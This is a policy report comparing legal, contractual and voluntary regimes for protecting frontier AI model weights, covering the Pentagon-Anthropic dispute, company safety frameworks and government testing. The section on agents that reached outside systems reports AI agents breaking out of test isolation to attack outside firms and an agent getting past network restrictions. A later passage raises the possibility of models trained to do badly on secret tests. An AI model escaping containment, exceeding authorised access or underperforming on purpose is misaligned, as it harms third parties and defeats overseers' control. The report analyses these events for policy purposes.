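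Anthropic could bear the cost, whatever the true figure. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever. It also kept its restrictions. Developers might not refuse a security clause as firmly, since Anthropic was defending limits it considered a matter of principle and it already favours stronger security. But a firm that found a security clause expensive would know that it could survive without the Pentagon.

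The department also had to replace software that its staff were using. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026), and said it would no longer depend on a single provider. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that nine days later, the department still expected to need until October to finish moving its classified work. The department had also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

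The department could replace Anthropic because other developers were available. If it imposed a security clause that none of them could meet, it would have to choose between waiving the clause and going without frontier AI. That is a good reason to start with requirements that at least two or three developers can already satisfy.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under one of them was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no notice or chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, a mistake the company could easily have corrected. *The Pentagon can stop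 buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act did require malicious intent.

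The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). This evidence was not especially strong. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

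The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

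### Contract power used for other aims

The Pentagon's best argument is that it needs reliable models, because soldiers could die if a model refused a request during an operation, and a commander can't stop to negotiate with a software company. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms also rule out weapons development and battlefield management, which makes Claude useless to many defence suppliers. Anthropic describes its restrictions much more narrowly. But an elected government can reasonably object when a private company decides which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out with a product they have bought.

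Anthropic can reply that it stated its limits in the contract and that the department was free to buy something else. The department did not need a label meant for hostile suppliers to do that. The department answers that ending its own contract would not be enough, because contractors might build Claude into systems on which the military depends. That concern justifies a rule about those systems, but not pressing contractors to drop Anthropic in unrelated work, let alone punishing the company for talking to the press.

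The appeals court's reasoning could help a security regime. If the department does not have to prove bad intent, it can exclude a well-meaning developer whose defences are so weak that a foreign state could alter its model, which is a supply chain risk in the ordinary sense of the term. But every developer trains its own models and most send updates, so the same reasoning might let a Defense Secretary exclude almost any of them after a disagreement about something else. That danger makes federal contracts less attractive to developers and therefore less effective as a way to improve security.

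Excluding a developer from defence contracts also takes its weights out of the security regime. The military has had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Even a strong clause under section 1513 would bind only firms that still have a defence agreement. An argument about autonomous weapons could therefore leave Anthropic's Mythos model outside the department's security rules, even though Michael himself called its hacking abilities "a separate national security moment".

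Congress or the department could reduce this problem by keeping security terms separate from terms of use. The department would exclude a developer on security grounds only if the developer had failed a published requirement, undergone an independent test and been given a fixed time to repair the fault. GSA's June draft already includes notice and a chance to correct problems before termination for cause. A developer could then let government testers into its network without giving up its say over how the military uses its models.

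## Company commitments and voluntary cooperation with government

Most of the security around frontier models is voluntary. Developers write their own policies and decide when to tighten them, and they can decline the tests and advice the federal government offers. Refusing began to look riskier during 2026. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and critics now describe the government's voluntary testing programme as a licensing system.

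### What five developers promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under most of these policies, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if the model passes a threshold.

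The table below compares the security commitments in five of these policies. Anthropic's row combines the policy it adopted in February 2026 with the security standard it began applying in May 2025. The other rows come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Companies can rewrite these policies when they like, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its own.

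| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers named | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons, or a sharp speed-up of AI research | Criminal groups, industrial spies and most insiders | The company, through published risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | A "High" rating for biological and chemical, hacking or self-improvement abilities | None specified | An internal safety group, with outside audits of security controls |
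| Google DeepMind | Set levels of ability in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Those of RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the ability | Internal review bodies |
| Meta | A "High" or "Critical" rating for catastrophic risk from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons | None specified | Senior managers |
| xAI | No separate trigger | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | The company |

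The third column mostly omits foreign intelligence services. Google DeepMind recommends SL4, which should stop most state hacking, only for a model that could fully automate AI research. It recommends SL2, which a crime syndicate could probably defeat, for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction. SL2 seems low for a model whose theft could lead to mass deaths.

The triggers for stronger security also come late, because a developer learns that a model has passed a threshold by testing it, often when training is nearly over. CSET warned that protecting weights against a state could take years, so a company that waits for the test result will have a model worth stealing long before its defences are ready. The company's own employees also judge the result, although the company would have to pay for the upgrade.

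*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on risk management in general. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field, but the gap between the median and 54 per cent is harder to excuse, because at least one company has already adopted each of the missing practices.

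### Revisions under pressure

Anthropic has twice loosened its policy when the old version was becoming hard to comply with. In May 2025 it was about to release a model that it thought might help people make biological weapons, so its policy required a stricter security standard. Eight days before putting that standard into effect, Anthropic amended it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Most of the standard stayed in place, but an employee who knows the company's defences well is among the people best placed to steal a model.

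The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed from its policy a promise to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

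Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Kaplan makes a strong argument against Anthropic pausing alone, because its rivals would almost certainly have carried on. But the old promise was also useful inside the company. A manager who wanted to put off an expensive security project risked delaying the next model. A roadmap puts less pressure on that manager, since the company can miss a target, explain why in its next report and keep training.

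OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written exceptions of their own. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it must announce the change and keep the overall risk from rising much. Google DeepMind warns that its security levels do far less good unless the rest of the industry adopts them. Each company has a reasonable case, but the exceptions mean that one careless developer near the frontier could lead three others to weaken their commitments.

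### Agents that reached outside systems

The incidents of 2026 tested these companies' ability to contain their own models. OpenAI ran a hacking test on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated during the test, but between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

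Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

The incidents are only indirect evidence about the risk of theft, because containing a model is a different problem from keeping intruders out, and companies may guard the servers that hold their weights better than their test machines. Still, a company that took a week to discover that its agents had attacked another firm might also miss an intruder copying the weights.

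The developers also took costly steps that no law required. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and let METR investigate what the agents had done. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training, and the company paused training again and more widely. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

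These pauses are better evidence of good intentions than any published policy, because the companies lost time in a close race, but they are weaker evidence that self-correction is enough. OpenAI had another escape within weeks of its first pause. It also began its July investigation with help it would not have after a theft of weights, because the victim was another company that noticed the attack and made it public.

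### What the industry bodies ask of members

Developers already cooperate on security through two main groups. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit set up by the industry to work on the safety and security of the most advanced models. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a broader membership that includes Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and OpenAI. Mitch and colleagues describe both as places to share information and develop good practice. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. CoSAI builds open-source security tools and encourages companies to adopt common standards.

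Mitch and colleagues' list of the two groups' activities includes nothing like an audit, a certificate or a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends combining ordinary measures, such as physical security, with new ones designed for frontier models. The advice is useful, but there is no certificate for a member to lose by ignoring it. Another Forum report describes the safeguards that members use or are researching but leaves out organisational security, so a customer could not use it to compare how well members guard their model weights.

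Firms share information voluntarily because it helps them. A developer that spots a fake recruiter trying to trick its engineers can warn other firms with little effort and expect similar warnings in return. Asking firms to pay for SL4 demands much more of them. To do that, either group would have to become something like FASSO, with auditors and the power to withdraw a certificate. The electricity industry's experience suggests that even this might not work until a government backed it.

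### Licensed private overseers

Legal protection might persuade developers to accept oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private overseers. Each overseer would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose an overseer, meet its standards and submit to yearly audits. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer under tort law.

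A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The overseer could also withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The commission would re-examine each overseer periodically and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with electricity and telephones. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and AI has even more possible uses than a telephone. Lawsuits would also leave the first real standards for AI to judges and juries with no special knowledge of it. They are an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money courts award in tort cases. But as Ball acknowledges, many industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Developers would get the protection first, so the overseers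 would have to be strict from the start.

As with California's SB 813, the danger is that developers would choose the most lenient overseer. Ball would discourage this by removing legal protection from every developer certified by an overseer that loses its licence, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue, could save $40 million a year by switching to a lenient overseer, but would face $2 billion in lawsuits if it lost its protection. Switching would save it money on average only if the chance of the overseer losing its licence was below 2 per cent a year.

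The threat works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If one overseer certified three of them, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure. Ball calls the measure "a blunt instrument" and reserves it for serious misconduct. The commission could soften it by giving innocent developers 90 days to find another overseer, but then Larkspur would risk much less by choosing a lenient one. A better compromise might give the extra time only to developers that could immediately pass a stricter overseer's audit.

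The small number of developers also makes it hard for an overseer to be independent, whatever the rules say, because an overseer with only two clients can hardly afford to lose one. Ball suggests making the overseer's staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry, but neither measure would reduce the overseer's need for fees. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a different plan that also relies on private assessors, suggests that with only about five developers, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently.

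The proposal could improve the security of weights, though mostly indirectly. Developers probably do not much fear being sued by someone hurt with a stolen model, because the victim might never find out which model the thief used. They have more reason to fear lawsuits over what their ordinary customers do. An overseer could make good network security a condition of protection from those lawsuits, which would give Larkspur a financial reason to guard its weights even if nobody ever sued it over a theft.

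### Government help without compulsion

The fourth option that Mitch and colleagues describe, alongside SAFE-AI, SecureAI and FASSO, has no enforcement. Developers would continue to regulate themselves, and the government would help them with standards, intelligence, security tests and staff vetting.

The work on standards would fill gaps in existing guidance. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five well-known sets of security rules and found several that no formal standard covers in detail, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights and the use of four independent layers of defence. The government could also pay for trials of confidential computing, which keeps data in an isolated part of the hardware while a program uses it. Nobody has yet used it at the scale needed to train a frontier model. Writing standards costs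 little, but the standards agency NIST works slowly, and if it hurried, it might settle on a method before anyone knew which was best.

One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much short-lived technical intelligence, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Interviewees also found the number of agencies confusing, and Mitch and colleagues suggest naming one agency as the developers' main contact.

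One example is a phishing campaign against AI developers. Intelligence officers would write a summary that left out their secret sources, and the lead agency would pass it to the developers. The developers' security teams would search their systems for signs of the campaign and report what they found, even if it was nothing. The agency would then combine the answers without naming the companies, and intelligence officers could send more detail to those that had been targeted. Giving some of the developers' employees security clearances would allow fuller briefings, but those employees could not repeat most of what they heard to their colleagues.

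Government hackers could also test developers' defences. Commercial testers usually spend two or three months on a job, whereas a CISA team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network as a skilled foreign state would. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. Such tests would give a developer much better evidence of whether it meets SL4 than a commercial audit could.

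Such teams are scarce, and CISA lost some of its testers in 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let officials into their networks, because the results could invite regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens. That should build trust, although defenders who know about an attack will perform better than they would without warning.

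The government could help with vetting in one of three ways:

- It could give security clearances to staff in sensitive jobs. This is the most thorough check, but only American citizens are eligible, and the agency responsible already has a backlog.
- It could check people for ties to foreign intelligence services without granting a clearance, and let the company decide what to do with the results. Foreign staff might be eligible, but the agency would need new legal authority.
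- It could compare names with security databases and return a simple pass or fail, much as it did for chemical plants. This would be quicker, but outdated records could wrongly block someone, and an employee who sold secrets to pay off debts might pass.

Free security tests, intelligence and vetting from government can change a developer's decision in the same way as a fine. In the hypothetical theft at the start of the report, a $100 million security programme was worth only $50 million to the developer. If government help replaced half of that spending, the developer would break even. But the companies with the poorest security may be the least likely to ask for this help, because they have more to hide from government testers.

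### The executive order and the hidden framework

The federal government's 2026 voluntary programme deals mainly with models' capabilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

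Trump had refused to sign a draft in May that would have let companies provide access up to 90 days before a wider release, according to Gizmodo. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that the period was shortened to address the industry's concerns. Both versions ruled out using the programme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The order requires protection for models while the government has access to them, including safeguards against insiders, but it sets no security standard for the developer's own network. Larkspur could therefore give the NSA every model 30 days early and still keep the weights on a server that an amateur could break into.

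The agencies met the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what their framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into outside companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret after concern about such threats had grown. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

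The government has a good reason to keep the test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the designation. But that does not justify hiding the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can challenge it, since none of this would reveal the questions.

American models with openly published weights are reportedly exempt from US frontier model review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption hardly matters for theft, but for preventing misuse, a check before release matters more for these models than for those that run only on the developer's servers. A developer can switch off or restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

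The government also has few civilian experts to do the testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hoped this would bring the centre more money and attention, while others feared politics would influence its findings.

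### The June letter and the delayed release

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to impose the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable. According to Slaughter and May, limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States even after the department lifted its restrictions.

It was unclear whom in government a company should contact with concerns. Amazon reportedly raised its concerns about Mythos with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. The lawyers raise a wider concern that decisions in this area depend on the personalities of a few officials, several of whom have since left.

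OpenAI had a smoother experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone but limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a full release. The request had delayed the full release by about 12 days.

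### The White House accord

Trump and six technology companies signed a further agreement on 29 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review their compliance. They set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

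| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first meeting of the board committee |

The companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their controls are a direct response to the summer's incidents and are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published milestones do not mention outsiders stealing a model.

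The outside auditor is the most promising part of the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to give outside evaluators a place inside their companies, but the accord extends a form of independent checking to firms that had made no such promise. Its value will depend on details that the White House has not announced, such as whether the auditor can publish its findings. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as happens with payment cards and defence suppliers. They will also write their own minimum standards, so an auditor might have to approve a company that had met only a very low standard.

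A company that broke the accord would risk bad publicity and Trump's anger. After what happened to Anthropic in June, the risk of angering him could be a serious deterrent, but a developer on good terms with him might have little to fear.

### Is this licensing?

Some critics think the administration already decides which models companies may release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the testing framework is "voluntary" only in name. Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote both that article and the one on the framework's open questions, so they represent one critic's view. Two law firms raised milder versions of the concern in June. Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the programme, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether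 officials might use early access to win concessions.

OpenAI's delay is the best evidence for the claim. No law required the company to hold GPT-5.6 back, but it did so two weeks after the government showed that it could take a competitor's models off the market. Even without a written threat, a developer could infer from that action what might happen if it refused. Conner adds that the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over its military contract, which gave other companies another reason to avoid a dispute.

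The Anthropic episode fits the claim less well. The Commerce Department acted against models already available, because of a reported weakness in their guardrails. It did not publicly accuse Anthropic of skipping a test, and the testing framework did not exist yet. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The exemption for open-weight models would also be a large gap in a licensing system.

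A clearer test of whether the programme is voluntary would be a developer declining to show the government a powerful model and releasing it anyway. The programme would be voluntary in practice if the developer then faced no consequences, such as an export-control letter the next week. The public cannot see how often companies have declined, because the White House has not published the framework or a list of participants.

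On the present evidence, the government has an informal veto over when the leading closed models are released, and developers have good reason to obey it. In one respect this is worse for them than licensing, under which a company that meets the published conditions can insist on a licence and go to court if an official refuses. If the government gives a company "the green light" and changes its mind the following month, the company has nothing to rely on in court. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court, which would preserve the government's power to act quickly in an emergency.

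The veto has so far done little to secure model weights, because officials have used it to control who gets access to a model and when. They could also use it to seek better protection, for instance by offering faster reviews to developers that let NSA hackers test their networks. This would benefit both sides if the government published the terms. If it made the offer privately, developers would have to guess at another unwritten condition, and outsiders could not tell whether two companies had received the same deal.

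## Weighing security, compliance and burden

Mitch and colleagues rated their four options on security, compliance and burden. They did so in 2025, before any American law on the security of frontier developers had taken effect and before the government's disputes with Anthropic.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
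| Condition of federal contracts (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The original table rates how well each option keeps the burden down, so its "High" for industry certification means a light burden. The last column above reverses those ratings to make them easier to read.

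A later table in the same study lists the burden of industry certification as moderate rather than low, the same as for federal contracts. If the burden is low, industry certification beats self-regulation on two criteria and ties on burden. If it is moderate, federal contracts beat industry certification on two criteria and tie on burden, which leaves little reason to prefer an industry scheme.

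Each rating could be partly right. An industry scheme costs the industry as a whole little if few firms join or if members set themselves easy rules. But a firm that joined FASSO would pay for an outside audit, regular scans and repeat assessments, much as it would to sell to the government. "Moderate" seems more accurate for any scheme strict enough to be worth having.

### How RAND reached the ratings

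The ratings are based mainly on case studies of American security regimes. Mitch and colleagues count seven, though one of their tables lists eight. They chose regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether firms had to take part, then looked for patterns.

They also held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Relatively few worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over. The interviews provide limited support for the ratings, because most of the questions were about which security measures developers found hardest and how the government could help. The published questions cover whether a bigger government role would be valuable, but not how the four options compare.

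A more serious gap is that little public information exists on how secure firms are under each regime, so Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which kind works best. They also warn that political bargains shaped these regimes, so a feature that looks like deliberate design may be a compromise. The ratings are informed judgements about what each option could achieve, and the "High" rating for SAFE-AI is a forecast about a law that has not been passed.

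The criteria also overlap. Mitch and colleagues mark the contract regime down on both security and compliance because firms can stay out of it, so adding up the ratings would count coverage twice.

Their longer comparison mentions two advantages that have no column in the summary. The government could set up a contract regime more quickly because the purchasing rules already exist. Developers that help write an industry scheme's rules may also follow them more willingly, whereas a government regime risks a "checklist mentality", with firms doing only the minimum. Adding columns for speed and industry support would make the two middle options look better.

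### The ratings against the record

The nuclear security rules support the high ratings for a statute, since operators face mock attacks and can lose their licences. The health rules contradict the rating for compliance, because audits found widespread violations among organisations that had been subject to the law for years. The chemical rules qualify the rating for security, because officials did not revise their cyber guidance for eleven years. All three regimes had the force of law, so legal force cannot explain why one worked better than the others. The nuclear regulator also had regular tests and steady fee income.

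California's SB 53 shows that a law can also be easy to comply with and achieve little. It binds the largest developers but lets them decide how much security to promise.

SAFE-AI as drafted would plausibly impose a heavy burden, partly because its lowest tier covers university groups and other small developers. A statute does not have to include them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require audits only of large developers.

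A "medium" rating seems generous for contracts with AI developers. The 2019 audit of defence suppliers found faults at all nine companies it examined, and the Pentagon has since suspended its move to outside assessors. FedRAMP does better because an assessor tests each cloud service. But most defence suppliers need the Pentagon's business, while Anthropic gets less than 1 per cent of its revenue from government contracts and refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. The "medium" rating for burden is harder to judge because a frontier developer could easily afford an ordinary assessment but would find SL5 extremely demanding.

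The record mostly supports a rating of "Medium-low" for industry certification. Utilities broke voluntary standards before the 2003 blackout, and approved scanning companies passed an online shop that researchers had deliberately filled with flaws. The nuclear operators' institute is the main exception, but its members shared a fear of accidents and had a strong federal regulator behind them, and AI developers have neither to the same degree.

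Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop developing models it could not make safe supports the low ratings for self-regulation. OpenAI's pauses in training are evidence against them, because they delayed the company in a close race. The burden rating fits the events of 2026 least well. Mitch and colleagues expected self-regulation to impose no burden because firms would choose their own practices, but government pressure led Anthropic to switch off two models and OpenAI to delay a release.

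### Five developers and one stolen model

An example with invented figures shows how much coverage can matter. Five developers hold equally dangerous models, and a hostile state needs to steal only one. Without any regime, each developer has a 40 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year.

| Regime | Each developer's chance of theft | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
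| None | 40% at all five | 92% |
| Contracts that bind three developers | 8% at three, 40% at two | 72% |
| Industry scheme that all five join | 20% at all five | 67% |
| Statute | 10% at all five | 41% |
| Statute that firms meet only on paper | 20% at all five | 67% |

The last column gives the chance of at least one theft, which is 1 minus the product of the five developers' chances of avoiding one. Under the statute, each developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a theft, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59, or 41 per cent. Under contracts, three developers have a 92 per cent chance and two have a 60 per cent chance, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.92³ × 0.6²) = 1 − 0.28, or 72 per cent.

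The three developers with contracts are the best protected in the table, but the chance of a theft from at least one developer is 72 per cent, higher than under the industry scheme. Perfect security at those three would reduce it only to 64 per cent, because the other two would be no better protected. Persuading a fourth developer to sign would reduce it to 57 per cent.

The industry scheme depends just as much on who takes part. If one member left and its risk returned to 40 per cent, the overall chance would rise from 67 to 75 per cent, higher than under contracts.

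A statute loses its advantage if firms comply only on paper. Suppose all five developers write the required plans, but nobody tests their defences and each still has a 20 per cent chance of theft. The chance of at least one theft is then 67 per cent, the same as under the industry scheme, and taxpayers also fund a regulator. The early health rules worked in much this way, with a legal duty on everyone and very little checking.

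The example treats each theft as independent, but developers share suppliers and software, so one flaw could expose several. In the extreme case, where any attack that succeeds against one developer also succeeds against every less protected one, the chance of at least one theft equals the risk at the weakest developer. That risk is 10 per cent under a working statute, 20 per cent under the industry scheme and 40 per cent under contracts, so the three regimes rank in the same order as before. Attackers can also choose their targets. A state that found three developers well defended might concentrate on the other two, which would make the gap in coverage more dangerous.

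The result depends heavily on the assumption that the models are equally dangerous. If the two developers without contracts were years behind the leaders, a theft from them might do little harm, and contracts with the other three could provide most of the protection the public needs. A government considering a contract regime should therefore find out which developers would refuse to sign, and how capable their models are, before it considers stricter terms.

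The less auditors can see, the more easily a statute could become a paperwork exercise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out serious deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the paper recommends the lowest for frontier AI generally and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Any regime set up soon would therefore have to accept some risk that a developer could mislead its auditors. Staged attacks would reduce that risk, because a tester who copies the weights has proved the defences inadequate, whatever the company says in its documents.

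### What should decide the choice

Mitch and colleagues advise decision-makers to consider why they want a regime, how serious the risk is and whether market incentives are enough to address it. Someone who expects a catastrophe may want a statute with strict standards, while someone who sees a more moderate danger may prefer industry certification or voluntary cooperation.

The invented theft that cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion shows how the gravity of the risk and the strength of market incentives can be weighed together. A $100 million security programme that cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points is worth its cost if the total loss would exceed $2 billion. The developer would bear $1 billion of that, so the programme is justified if the public's loss would exceed $1 billion. A sceptic who thought the $20 billion figure was ten times too high should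 therefore still want the programme, but someone who put the public's loss at $200 million should leave the decision to the developer.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of these each had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These judgements cover AI as a whole, so they do not show how much of the danger would come from stolen models.

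Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives both labs and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety. Labs' weak incentives are a reason for compulsory rules, but if governments have the same problem, a regulator may not require much more than the market does. A government that sees itself in a race with China might want stronger protection against theft but still hesitate to impose rules that slow its own companies.

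The choice also depends on which attackers the regime must stop. Protection against criminals requires roughly SL3, which an industry body could plausibly mandate. An industry body is less able to help against foreign intelligence services, because it cannot collect secret intelligence, grant security clearances or send government hackers to test a network. If a statute required protection against states without providing such help, developers would have to do something that even nuclear operators don't have to do alone.

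If the danger is close, speed may matter more than the quality of the final rules. Mitch and colleagues expect contracts to be quicker than a statute, but the record only partly supports this. The Pentagon took five years to bring CMMC into contracts. A year after Congress ordered security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires, it is unclear whether they exist. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, RAND concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because AI is advancing faster than they can make policy. This is a reason to involve large customers and insurers, which can act under existing law. However, customers mostly want protection for their own data.

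The choice of regime also depends on which ones can be adopted. Presidents can change purchasing rules without Congress, and developers can form a certification body whenever they agree on one, but a filibuster or veto can block a federal statute. States have been much more active than Congress. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Their subjects ranged from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, so the total is weak evidence of support for security rules. Still, California and Illinois have shown that states can impose duties on frontier developers while Congress debates, although states lack the federal government's intelligence about foreign hackers.

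### What 24 experts thought of regulation

In March 2026, RAND also published a much less favourable assessment of compulsory rules. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds and can reconsider their answers in light of the group's. The three rounds took place online in January and February 2025. Romanosky had also peer reviewed the study by Mitch and colleagues.

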